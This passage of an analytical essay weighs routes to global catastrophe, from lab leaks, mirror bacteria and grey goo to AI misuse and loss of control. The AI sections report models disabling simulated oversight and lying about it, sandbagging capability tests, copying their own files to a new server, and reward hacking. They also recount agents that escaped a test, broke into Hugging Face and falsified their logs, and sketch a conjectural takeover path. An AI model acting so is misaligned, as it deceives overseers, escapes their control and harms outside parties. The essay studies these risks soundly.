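Engineered organisms could cause a catastrophe through an accident, deliberate misuse, or an unforeseen ecological effect. There is strong evidence that pathogens escape from laboratories. Wilson cites a woman's death in 1978 from smallpox that came from a laboratory on the floor below, escapes of the SARS virus in Singapore, Taiwan and China, and a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that probably came from a leaking pipe. He also reports a belief that the swine flu pandemic of the late 2000s began in a Chinese laboratory, but genetic studies later traced the 2009 virus to pigs in Mexico. The belief seems to come from confusion with a different H1N1 outbreak in 1977. That virus closely resembled strains from around 1950, and many virologists suspected that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they were right, research has already started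 one worldwide outbreak, though a fairly mild one.

A catastrophe would also require a pathogen that is both very contagious and very deadly, which is why the altered H5N1 bird flu virus caused such alarm. By early 2012 the natural virus had killed 346 people, about 60 per cent of those with reported infections. Wilson acknowledges that this figure overstates the true death rate, because many milder cases go unreported. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but the versions made in 2011 by Ron Fouchier's Dutch laboratory and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do.

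The dispute was at first about publication. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Influenza researchers then voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had been published by the end of June.

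Publication did not settle whether the experiments were worth doing. Health officials would now know what to look for if the virus acquired the same changes in nature, but that helps only if they can recognise the changes in time and respond effectively. Critics pointed out that neither laboratory had used the highest level of containment, and that other scientists had quickly reproduced earlier advances once the details were public. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, predicted that the virus would "inevitably escape, and within a decade". That decade ended in 2021 with no known escape, although the journalist Alison Young reported a needle injury and a detached breathing hose at the Wisconsin laboratory. Neither incident is known to have infected anyone. Ten years without a known escape are weak evidence that the research is safe, but they are some evidence against Ebright's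 claim that an escape was inevitable.

The weakest step in this route is the assumption that the virus would stay as deadly once it became contagious. Wilson repeats a calculation that a seasonal flu as deadly as H5N1 would kill 20 million Americans a year, or one in fifteen. This requires about a ninth of the population to catch it and 60 per cent of those to die. In Fouchier's published experiments, the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die. Natural H5N1 can also be mild, as it was for most of the farm workers who caught it after it reached American dairy cattle in 2024.

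Suppose, however, that a virus did combine the two properties. Let *R* be the average number of people whom each patient infects at the start of the outbreak. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of the population that is eventually infected, *z*, satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If *R* is 2, *z* is about 80 per cent, so a virus with a death rate of 60 per cent would kill 48 per cent of humanity. If *R* is 5, over 99 per cent of people catch the virus, but at the same death rate about 40 per cent of humanity still survives. The model also ignores that frightened people stay at home. Extinction would require a virus that kills almost everyone it infects and reaches remote islands and polar stations before their inhabitants isolate themselves. An accident with an engineered virus could therefore be a global catastrophe. It would be an existential one only if the survivors failed to recover,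 and there is much less evidence for that.

### Deliberate misuse

Misuse could be worse than an accident because someone who wants to cause mass death can choose the pathogen, whereas an accident involves whatever a laboratory happens to be studying. But past attacks are less alarming than past leaks. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring over 5,000. Wilson counts this as bioterrorism, but the cult used sarin, which is a chemical. It had earlier tried biological weapons and killed nobody with them, although it had money and trained scientists. In 1984 another cult contaminated restaurant salads in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed none.

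Governments have had more success. Baum and Wilson mention the Soviet Union's efforts to engineer highly virulent, antibiotic-resistant anthrax. But a government has a strong reason not to release a contagious disease, because it might spread to and kill its own people.

The weakest evidence is therefore for the step in which someone with the skill to make such a weapon also wants to use it. This combination has been rare, and its rarity may be most of our protection. Wilson worries mainly because the skill is becoming easier to acquire as equipment gets cheaper, and AI systems that help with biology could speed this up. A successful attack could certainly be a global catastrophe. To be an existential one, it would have to overcome the same limits as an accident, though an attacker could at least try to overcome them.

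### Mirror bacteria

Ecological damage used to look like the least dangerous of the biological routes. Wilson noted that genetically modified crops had not produced the "super weeds" that environmentalists feared. Baum and Wilson thought engineered microbes might outcompete natural ones, but that the risks "likely fall short of a GCR" (global catastrophic risk). Biologists have since identified a possible exception.

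Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in mirror-image form. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

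In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, called on scientists not to create such a cell. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several researchers who had regarded mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Their argument has five steps:

1. A mirror bacterium could feed itself. Some nutrients have no handedness, and many common bacteria can live on those alone.
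2. It could enter the body. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them.
3. The immune system might fail to respond. Immune defences depend heavily on molecular shape, and in experiments mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.
4. It would have few natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
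5. It could therefore spread like an invasive species, evolve, and infect people, animals and plants again and again.

The evidence is good for some of these steps and poor for others. Resistance to viruses follows almost directly from the chemistry. The evidence on immunity comes from mirror molecules, not living mirror cells, so it shows that some defences would be weaker but not that all would fail. The fifth step has the weakest support, because it requires the bacterium to grow well enough in the wild to persist and spread. Adamala and colleagues say only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

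Other scientists have attacked the fifth step. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling suggesting that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. The biochemist Andrew Ellington raised a similar objection in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* and thought the alarm was premature. A mirror cell would be badly suited to most of the food around it. The review article *Microbial Primer* explains that mirror *E. coli* would prefer left-handed sugars, while ordinary cells prefer the right-handed ones that natural organisms make.

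The disagreement depends on whether mirror bacteria would gain more by avoiding viruses and predators than they would lose by finding less food. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ordinary bacteria in a lake add 50 per cent to their numbers each day by dividing and lose 45 per cent to viruses and predators, for a net gain of 5 per cent. If mirror bacteria add only 20 per cent but lose only 10 per cent, their net gain is 10 per cent and they grow faster than the ordinary bacteria. If they add only 12 per cent, their net gain is 2 per cent and they grow more slowly. Nobody can measure these rates for mirror bacteria because they do not exist.

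Mirror bacteria might be dangerous inside the body even if other microbes outcompeted them in lakes and soil, because blood contains nutrients and very few competing microbes. The first mirror cells would probably be too fragile to survive outside a laboratory, but *Microbial Primer* judges that making them hardier would be fairly easy compared with building them at all. Adamala and colleagues distrust built-in safeguards, such as a dependence on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, for the same reason. Someone else could remove a safeguard, and evolution or human error might defeat it. They also doubt that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect more than a fraction of the living world.

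Crops deserve as much attention as human infection. Nick Talbot, one of the 38 authors, considers it "very likely" that a mirror bacterium could infect some plants, according to The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*. A bacterium that damaged a few crops, or infected only some species, could cause a global catastrophe. If it infected most plants and animals and stayed in the soil and water, the threat could be existential, because survivors of the first wave would remain exposed and have little to eat. This makes mirror bacteria a more credible route to extinction than an engineered flu, although nobody has made a mirror bacterium.

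### The call for restraint

Adamala and colleagues recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, unless compelling evidence shows the dangers are not extraordinary. They would also stop the production of complete sets of mirror genes or proteins. They would still allow most work on individual mirror molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

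This reverses the usual burden of proof, but it sacrifices unusually little. Mirror bacteria might help manufacture mirror drugs, but chemists can make those drugs in other ways. Someone who thinks the worst case is very unlikely can therefore still agree that nobody should build the organism. The same reasoning would not justify a ban on something with large benefits, such as vaccine research.

Much of the scientific disagreement is about the research that would come before a living mirror cell. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, called for scientists to bridge their differences. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (*MIT Technology Review*, April 2026), he describes mirror organisms as far beyond present science and a broad moratorium as premature. Futurism's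 *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reports that the biochemist Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early.

The warning has nevertheless influenced funders and international bodies. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In September 2025 scientists met in Manchester and at the U.S. National Academies to discuss where the limits should lie. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief says that mirror life could threaten humanity in some scenarios and calls for international "red lines" before anyone can make it. At a meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, argued for a few narrow prohibitions rather than a sweeping framework.

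In July 2026 the American research institute RAND published a report on prevention. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work openly with China. Kalra and colleagues argue that governments cannot wait for a warning, because the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. But they start from the biologists' assessment of the danger, so their report adds no evidence that the assessment is right.

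*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that mirror bacteria were still hypothetical in July 2026. Two people who helped write the original warning estimated in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be created in 10 to 30 years. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. Adamala told *Scientific American* that she could list the remaining steps and that none relied on a breakthrough that might never happen, but such a list does not show how long each step will take.

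### Nanoparticle toxicity

Nanoparticles do not copy themselves, so the harm they can do depends on how much factories make and how much people absorb. Wilson reports that over 800 products contained nanomaterials when he wrote. He worries that very small particles may get deeper into the lungs and blood vessels than ordinary dust, and that a substance that is safe in bulk may not be safe at that scale. Some particles can also pass through the cell walls of algae and bacteria or interfere with photosynthesis.

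This concern has some experimental support. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues put carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibres, into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others.

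Asbestos is a useful guide to how much harm toxic nanoparticles could do. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to workplace exposure to asbestos. Over fifty years, that rate would produce 10 million deaths, enough to meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe if one ignores how slowly the deaths occur. But asbestos was cheap and popular for decades before most countries restricted it, and regulators now examine new materials with that history in mind. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that factories treat nanoparticles as hazardous and avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. The European Union banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring in 2022 because its food safety agency could no longer rule out that the particles damage DNA.

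The weakest step is the assumption that billions of people will absorb a harmful dose before anyone notices. Experiments show only that certain particles can harm animals in large amounts. The most likely result is an occupational disease or a dangerous product, neither of which would be a global catastrophe or an existential one. A global catastrophe is possible if a toxic material becomes as common as asbestos was.

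### Grey goo

The more dramatic fears about nanotechnology began with *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. He imagined an "assembler" smaller than a cell that would build objects by placing molecules one after another. But a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an assembler that placed a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. Drexler's solution was for assemblers to build more assemblers. If each one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a single assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours.

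Drexler saw that self-replicating nanomachines might not stop copying themselves. Artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. This scenario, which came to be called "grey goo", would be an existential catastrophe by any definition, because nothing would survive.

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, tested the idea against physics in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). He assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would take about 100 megajoules of energy, nearly all of which would end up as heat. If replicators multiplied as fast as the bacterium that becomes 10¹⁵ kilograms in 100 doublings, half of that mass would appear in the last 20 minutes. During those minutes they would release heat at more than 200 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth,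 and the heat would destroy them long before then. Fuel is also a problem, because dry plant matter yields less than 20 megajoules per kilogram when it burns. A machine with no other source of energy would have to burn more than five kilograms for every kilogram it built.

Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need roughly 20 months to consume the living world. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect. This rules out destruction in days but not slower destruction, so it is reassuring only if somebody is watching for the heat and can stop the machines.

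The Royal Society's 2004 report raised a more basic objection, having found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that anyone could make such machines, and no interest in making them among mainstream scientists or companies. That year Chris Phoenix and Drexler himself argued, in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, that nobody would need them. A "nanofactory" could hold its tools in fixed positions, like a very small assembly line, and run on purified chemicals and electricity. One factory could make the parts for another, so output could still double repeatedly, but only while someone kept supplying the factories. Their machines could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve.

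This largely removes the risk of accidental grey goo. A machine that can live in the open must find and digest food, power itself and copy itself, and an engineer who wants a useful factory has no reason to add all of those abilities. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on dangerous replicators, since someone might build one on purpose. The weakest step is therefore the first, building a free-living artificial replicator. The same doubt does not apply in principle to mirror bacteria, because ordinary bacteria already feed and copy themselves outdoors.

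### Molecular manufacturing and new weapons

Even the safer nanofactory may be impossible. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine made of atoms would have fingers too fat to handle other atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells, build molecules precisely without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. In 2006 a committee of the U.S. National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing.

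Today's nanotechnology is impressive but very limited. In 1989 researchers at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms on a metal surface to spell the company's name, and in 2012 a team in Sydney made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom placed in silicon. Both teams used a microscope with an extremely fine tip, a method that is much too slow for making ordinary objects. Chemists can also fold strands of DNA into shapes a few nanometres across. In 2017 a group at New York University used such shapes to copy a pattern more than 7 million times in 24 cycles. The replication was exponential, but the researchers had to supply every component and control the temperature and light in each cycle. None of these methods amounts to a general-purpose factory, let alone one that can build another.

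If molecular manufacturing becomes possible, weapons are a greater danger than grey goo. Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons would be easier to build than free-living replicators and more likely to attract funding. Wilson cites a claim that nanotechnology weapons could do more damage than any existing weapons, including nuclear ones, and raises the possibility of an arms race. The weapons would not need to copy themselves if factories could produce them cheaply in enormous numbers.

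The route to catastrophe then resembles the one for nuclear war, in which rival states build weapons and eventually use them. Its weakest step is the assumption that the factories can exist at all. The claim about the weapons' power is also hard to assess, because nobody has designed them in any detail. A war with such weapons could be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if it killed everyone or left the survivors unable to rebuild.

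### How far Wilson's ranking has held

Wilson ranked bioengineering ahead of nanotechnology, and that ranking has held up well. Laboratories can still make and lose dangerous pathogens, while the molecular factories he expected within a few decades have not appeared.

Wilson's ranking within bioengineering needs more revision. He put the inheritable redesign of human beings in the future, but it began in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Wilson feared that altered people might enslave or fight unaltered ones. Nothing since then supports that fear, and a few gene-edited births do not threaten a global or existential catastrophe.

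Wilson did not anticipate mirror bacteria, which do not fit his division between an immediate biological danger and a future nanotechnological one. They would be a product of bioengineering, but they are at least a decade away, and their worst effects would resemble Drexler's runaway "bacteria" more than an influenza pandemic. Bioengineering therefore poses an immediate risk of global catastrophe and a later, less certain risk of extinction.

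## Tracing a route to catastrophe: artificial intelligence

In 2013 there were good reasons to consider AI a distant danger. Wilson cited a study finding that one human brain had about as much processing power as all the world's general-purpose computers combined in 2007, and he concluded that superhuman AI seemed "a long way off". The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level machines by the end of the 2020s, but the biologist Dennis Bray doubted that a programmed machine could rival the biochemistry of a living body.

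Wilson had no dangerous system to study, so he could only list what one might do. A computer in charge of nuclear weapons might break down, a programming error might set a machine against humanity, or machines might compete with people for scarce resources. He hardly considered that somebody might use a system that follows instructions to carry out an attack.

There is now some evidence on three routes from AI to catastrophe. The first is misuse, in which AI helps people do harm they already intend. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues an aim its developers did not intend, and nobody can stop it. The third is dependence or conflict, in which people rely too heavily on AI, or rival states use it recklessly, and cause a catastrophe nobody planned.

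| Route | Has happened | Seen only in tests | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks | AI beats most experts at solving laboratory problems on paper | An attacker uses AI to make a weapon that kills millions |
| Loss of control | AI agents escaped a test and broke into another company's computers | A model copies what looks like its own files to a new server | AI systems survive every attempt to stop them and take lasting power |
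| Dependence or conflict | Doctors became worse at a task after working with AI | AI models escalate simulated wars | Societies cannot take back decisions from AI, or AI helps start a nuclear war |

### Misuse

AI could make biological attacks more likely by giving would-be attackers the skill that most of them have lacked. They would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release something that spreads faster than health services can respond.

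AI clearly helps with the knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers have also used a model trained on biological data to design a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. Of 375 specialised biological AI tools in one survey, only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

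A test score does not show that an untrained person can do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on that question, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group.

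Nine successes are too few to make this result very reassuring. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

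Other results lean slightly in AI's favour. More of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of them grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the plausible range includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the AI users' opinion of AI fell over the weeks, perhaps because the models often recommended the wrong materials.

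The trial is good evidence that AI models with high test scores do not automatically help novices at a laboratory bench. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer, and none about newer systems, because the models all date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, but they also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

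Even a small benefit to attackers multiplies the existing risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided attackers would succeed once in 1,000 years. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the rate becomes once in about 700 years. If it also encourages ten times as many people to try, the rate becomes once in about 70 years. The trial measured AI's effect on the chance of success but not on the number of attempts.

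Developers have become less confident that their models are harmless. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or gave early warning that they might. By September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons, but not with novel ones. This does not rule out a global catastrophe, because known agents include smallpox, which is contagious and killed about three in ten of the people it infected. Extinction would almost certainly require a novel weapon. The companies choose the thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results themselves, and outsiders can check very little of this work.

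The evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have caught attackers, some linked to governments, using their models. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

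The difficult step in this route is getting from broken computers to mass death. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within six hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread around the world and cost an estimated $10 billion, an amount Bostrom and Cirkovic would consider too small for a global catastrophe. AI could let an attacker strike many more targets at once, but defenders can also use it to find flaws and repair them. To cause a catastrophe, an attack would have to shut down essential services in many countries for weeks or months, and nobody has shown that AI makes this possible.

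### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only through extreme sacrifice, or not at all. This requires a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to do so, and has the opportunity. Words such as "aim" and "tend" describe a system's behaviour here and do not imply that it feels or wants anything.

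A harmful tendency can arise by accident, because developers train AI systems by rewarding results and cannot foresee everything the rewards will encourage. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old location. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Current systems commonly find shortcuts to a reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking.

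Tests have also produced behaviour that looks much more like an attempt to escape control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with files described as its own, and the model copied them to a new server.

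These experiments show what a model can do in a situation designed to tempt it, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that such attempts usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect, and that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a serious loss of control.

### The Hugging Face incident

Five months later, in July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a real company. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, and they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they exploited security flaws to get around both restrictions, then broke into the servers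 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

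The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face was incidental to that goal. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check their methods, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

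Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and took part anyway. Others declined, and a few interfered with it. Some also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions because they expected a scoring program to read them, but people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all of them minor.

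The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the test. The company could have acted sooner, since in late May one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

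OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so it may overstate how well the system would have worked. The independent evidence is also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July, relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and did not verify OpenAI's own account.

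Still, several steps of this route that had been seen in the laboratory happened in the real world during the incident. The agents pursued an unintended aim, cooperated without permission, escaped confinement and falsified some records. They also sustained large projects for days by handing work to one another, which weakens the February conclusion that AI systems could not sustain long efforts. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test. They were pursuing a score and had no plan to keep running indefinitely.

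To cause a catastrophe, agents would have to do things nobody has yet seen them do. They might, for example, set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the monitoring that should reveal it, and influence the training of later models. If the company gave those models more and more of its work, and governments and armies came to depend on them, the agents could eventually hold power that people could not take back. This route is conjecture, though the July agents showed cruder versions of some of the abilities it requires. Each extra step would give people another chance to notice what the agents were doing.

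Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar escapes as agents improve. OpenAI is also changing its training so that agents stop or ask for help when a task turns out to be impossible. Nobody knows yet how well this training will work under the kind of pressure that led to the July attack.

### Dependence and conflict

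People could also lose control of important decisions without any agent escaping. They might hand work to AI, lose the ability to do or check it themselves, and then be unable to take it back when something goes wrong.

The evidence for the first part of this chain comes mostly from studies of individuals. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, the rate at which doctors detected tumours without AI fell by about 6 percentage points after they had worked with it for several months. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But a doctor who has lost some skill can regain it, and a hospital can test for the problem. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that such effects could add up to a failure of whole institutions, and nobody has a reliable way to measure this.

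Dependence could be more dangerous in a military crisis. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust the machine, or who had only seconds to overrule it, might not have done so. In a 2024 study of simulated international crises, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five language models they tested tended to escalate, in a few cases to the use of nuclear weapons. The simulations had no real consequences, and no government is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch, so the study is more a warning about a possible use of AI than evidence of a present danger.

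AI could also help a small group take or keep power. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with the chair of the safety report, Bengio worries that politicians could use AI to strengthen their hold on power and that companies could use it to preserve monopolies. This would become an existential harm only if the group could make its rule permanent. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Automation might reduce that dependence, though it is unknown by how much.

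### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who both contributed to the 2026 safety report, do not think these steps will lead to catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades and under human control. Factories took about forty years to reorganise themselves around the electric motor. Hospitals, banks and power companies are also slow to trust new software, because mistakes are expensive and regulators are watching. The delay gives people time to find faults.

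In their second argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. They argue that a system that misread a careless instruction badly enough to cause a disaster would first fail at many smaller jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. People can also limit a system they don't fully trust by restricting its access, recording its actions and requiring a second approval for risky ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort against misuse into defences outside the model, such as repairing vulnerable software, because a request often doesn't reveal what the person intends to do with the answer.

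The July incident supports part of this view, because it seems like an industrial accident with ordinary causes and remedies. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, switched off protections that its customers' products have, and did not follow up on early warnings. In a later test, restoring some of those protections reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

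But the agents also acquired access that nobody had given them. Adopting AI slowly and carefully limits what people allow a system to do, but it protects much less against a system that can break into other people's computers. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents at all. And if one of the world's leading AI companies did not use its own precautions when they were most needed, people's ability to control AI does not show that they will.

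In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already challenged the historical comparison. They argued that people adopt AI quickly and often without waiting for their employers or regulators. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many people can use a product without using it for much of their work. The critics' more serious point is that AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research without needing approval from a hospital or bank.

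The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In a joint essay of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if a system as capable as people at nearly everything arrived and spread in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is coming soon and how far people will keep checking AI as it improves. The evidence from 2026 counts against the expectation that agents would remain easy to confine, but it does not show that agents could defeat a determined effort to stop them.

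### From an incident to a catastrophe

An incident stays contained if people can stop the system, or repair the damage, before it affects things that large numbers of people need to survive. In July the damage affected only computers, and the people who responded could shut the agents down without their cooperation.

To cause a global catastrophe, harm from AI would have to reach food, power, medicine or weapons in many countries and last longer than supplies and repairs could cover. Using different systems gives organisations some protection, because those systems seldom fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world, grounding flights and delaying medical treatment. Technicians had nearly all of them working again within about a week. If most hospitals, utilities and armies came to rely on copies of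 the same few AI models, a similar fault could disrupt all of these institutions and also hinder the people repairing them.

A biological weapon is different because AI's part in the harm would end once the weapon existed. Switching off the model would not stop the disease, and whether humanity recovered would depend on the pathogen.

Losing control of AI would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never regain control. Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make computer chips and repair data centers. A system that killed everyone would soon stop working, unless machines had already taken over all of that work. This dependence makes a deliberate and lasting takeover by AI alone much harder, although a system might still cause extinction by acting in a way that also destroyed itself. People could permanently lose self-government with less automation, because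 they could survive and keep the machines running for whoever, or whatever, was in control.

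## Estimating a probability without a track record

A credible route to catastrophe shows that one could happen, but not how likely it is. With no past cases, an analyst has to rely on records of similar events, humanity's survival so far, combined estimates for each step towards a catastrophe, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments.

Every estimate needs a period, because a small yearly risk builds up. If a disaster has probability *q* each year, then:

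chance of at least one disaster in *n* years = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the yearly risk *q* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through one year safely is 0.999, and the chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 per cent. The risk over the century is therefore about 9.5 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a risk of about 63 per cent over a century.

The formula treats the yearly risk as constant and known. Suppose instead that an analyst sees a 10 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 1 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that there is no risk at all. The average is still 0.1 per cent a year, but the risk over the century is a tenth of 63 per cent, or 6.3 per cent.

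### Base rates and survival records

A base rate is the frequency with which similar events have happened, and natural pandemics have one. Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at 0.3 to 1.9 per cent, depending on the period. Those rates imply a 26 to 85 per cent chance of at least one such pandemic in a century, so the estimate is very uncertain even with four centuries of data.

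There has been no engineered pandemic in the 53 or so years that scientists have been splicing DNA, but this record rules out very little. With a yearly risk of 5.5 per cent, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of going 53 years without an engineered pandemic, yet one would be almost certain within a century. The record also comes mostly from years when the tools were cruder and fewer people had them.

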